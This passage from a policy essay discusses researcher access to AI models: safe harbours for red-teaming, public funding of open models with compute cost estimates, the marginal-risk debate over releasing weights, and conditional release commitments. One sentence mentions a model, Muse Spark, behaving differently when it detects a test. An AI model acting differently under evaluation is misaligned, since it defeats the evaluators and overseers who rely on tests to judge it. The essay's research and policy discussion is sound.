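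*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies for a legal commitment not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report their findings responsibly, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for doing so. Independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, which would keep ordinary misusers from claiming the same protection without letting companies choose their own critics.

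The protection against suspension may matter more in practice, because no change to copyright law would restore a suspended account. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over accounts and not from that law.

Safe harbours would make research on closed models less risky, but they wouldn't provide gradients or activations, or keep a retired model running. Researchers who work on downloaded weights don't risk losing an account, although a licence may still restrict what they do.

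### Public money for open models

Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in August 2025 to call for American laboratories dedicated to open models, with at least 10,000 leading chips. He had an interest in the outcome because he worked at Ai2, an obvious candidate for funding. Later that month, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science over five years, $75 million from the foundation and $77 million from Nvidia.

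Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. Running 10,000 of them all year would cost

10,000 × 8,760 × $2 ≈ $175 million.

The grant averages about $30 million a year. If Ai2 spent it all on chips and nothing on staff, it could run about 1,700.

The grant compares slightly better with the cost of training a single model. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost $62 million at the same rental rate, and about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations. A model at the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws would cost about $163 million on the same hardware, a little more than the five-year grant. Newer chips would lower that figure, but failed experiments, data and salaries would raise it. Meta expected to invest at least $130 billion in 2026, so the grant equals about ten hours of that investment, though the investment also pays for data centres with many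 other uses.

Public money could do more for safety research by replacing a kind of model that companies have stopped supplying. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B in about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at the same rental rate, or less than half of one year's grant. A later version, Llama 3.3 70B, was the basis for AuditBench, and Meta has released no Muse model of similar size. A public institute could publish a new dense model of about 70 billion parameters every year, with its base version, checkpoints and training data. That would probably help interpretability more than trying to catch up with Kimi. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public project, has trained a model of this size, Apertus.

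Grants also end, and Ai2's runs out around 2030. Half of it comes from a chipmaker that supports open models partly to sell hardware. Funders could reduce the risk by paying two institutes on overlapping terms, so that a single budget decision couldn't stop both. But even if Olmo were generously funded, researchers would still need Meta's cooperation to learn why Muse Spark behaves differently when it detects a test.

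### Should developers release weights dependably at all?

People who want steady releases argue that a company shouldn't decide when outsiders may check its work. *AxBench*, for example, might never have shown that simpler methods often beat Gemma Scope if Google had offered access only for projects it liked.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should be free to withhold models. They expected the risks of open release to outweigh the benefits for some future models, and recommended pursuing those benefits in other ways, including access for researchers. A company that has promised to release a model may discover a danger only after it has published the weights and can no longer recall them.

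An ability such as hacking makes a model's weights more dangerous to publish and gives outsiders more reason to examine the model. If developers are free to withhold any model they like, they will tend to withhold the ones that most need checking.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) tried to make the dispute more precise in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Their test has six steps:

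1. Identify the threat.
2. Establish how much of it exists without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out a test for how much risk open models add beyond existing technology. It applies the test to seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, biological weapons and fake sexual images, and finds that most earlier studies skipped some of the steps. The test doesn't always favour release, as the paper concludes that open image models have substantially increased the risk from non-consensual sexual images.

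Critics object that each release can raise the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with today's tools, and a new open model would raise that to 12, a marginal risk of 2 per 1,000. If five developers in turn each add 2, every increase looks modest, but the number of successful attackers doubles to 20. OpenAI's researchers gave the same warning about their own comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models.

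When a developer judges how much risk an open model would add, it should consider how dangerous the closed alternatives will be over the years in which people will use the open copies. If an attacker can already trick a closed model into helping, an open model with the same knowledge may add no risk at first. But the company can fix its closed model soon afterwards, and attackers could then get help from the open copies that the closed model no longer gives.

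The risk of rare disasters is even harder to assess. Millions of people attempt online fraud, so a lack of evidence that open models have increased it is somewhat reassuring. But so few people attempt to start a pandemic that the absence of one so far is little evidence that the next model is safe. For that kind of harm, an absolute limit on capability seems safer than a comparison with models others have released.

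### A promise with a condition

A developer could promise to release a model unless it crosses a stated threshold. Meta, for instance, could commit to publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 under Apache 2.0 by a certain date, unless outside evaluators found that malicious fine-tuning raised its biology or hacking capabilities above a fixed level.

Meta's and OpenAI's current frameworks describe when a model is too dangerous to release, but they don't oblige the company to release a model that passes. Meta keeps Muse Ember closed even though it is probably less dangerous than Muse Spark Open. If Meta had promised to release models that pass, it would have had to publish Ember or admit that it was protecting revenue.

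Such a promise meets the safety objection only if the threshold is absolute and the test allows for attackers who retrain the model. It also needs outside judges, because a company that wanted to publish could test too gently, and one that had changed its mind for commercial reasons could declare a harmless model dangerous. When results are unclear, the judges should lean towards withholding, because they can retest the model six months later but can't recall it once it is published.

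A promise like this would give researchers less each year as more models crossed the threshold. OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Sol, one of its cheaper models, Critical in cybersecurity, so it would probably not have to release Sol's weights. The developer should also say what researchers will get if a model fails the test, such as two years of supervised access to its activations, or a weaker model trained from the same base that passes.

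A delay of perhaps a year would make the promise cheaper because the company would earn most of a model's revenue before publishing it. The company could also see how people misused the model while it was offered only as a service, much as OpenAI watched for misuse during GPT-2's staged release.
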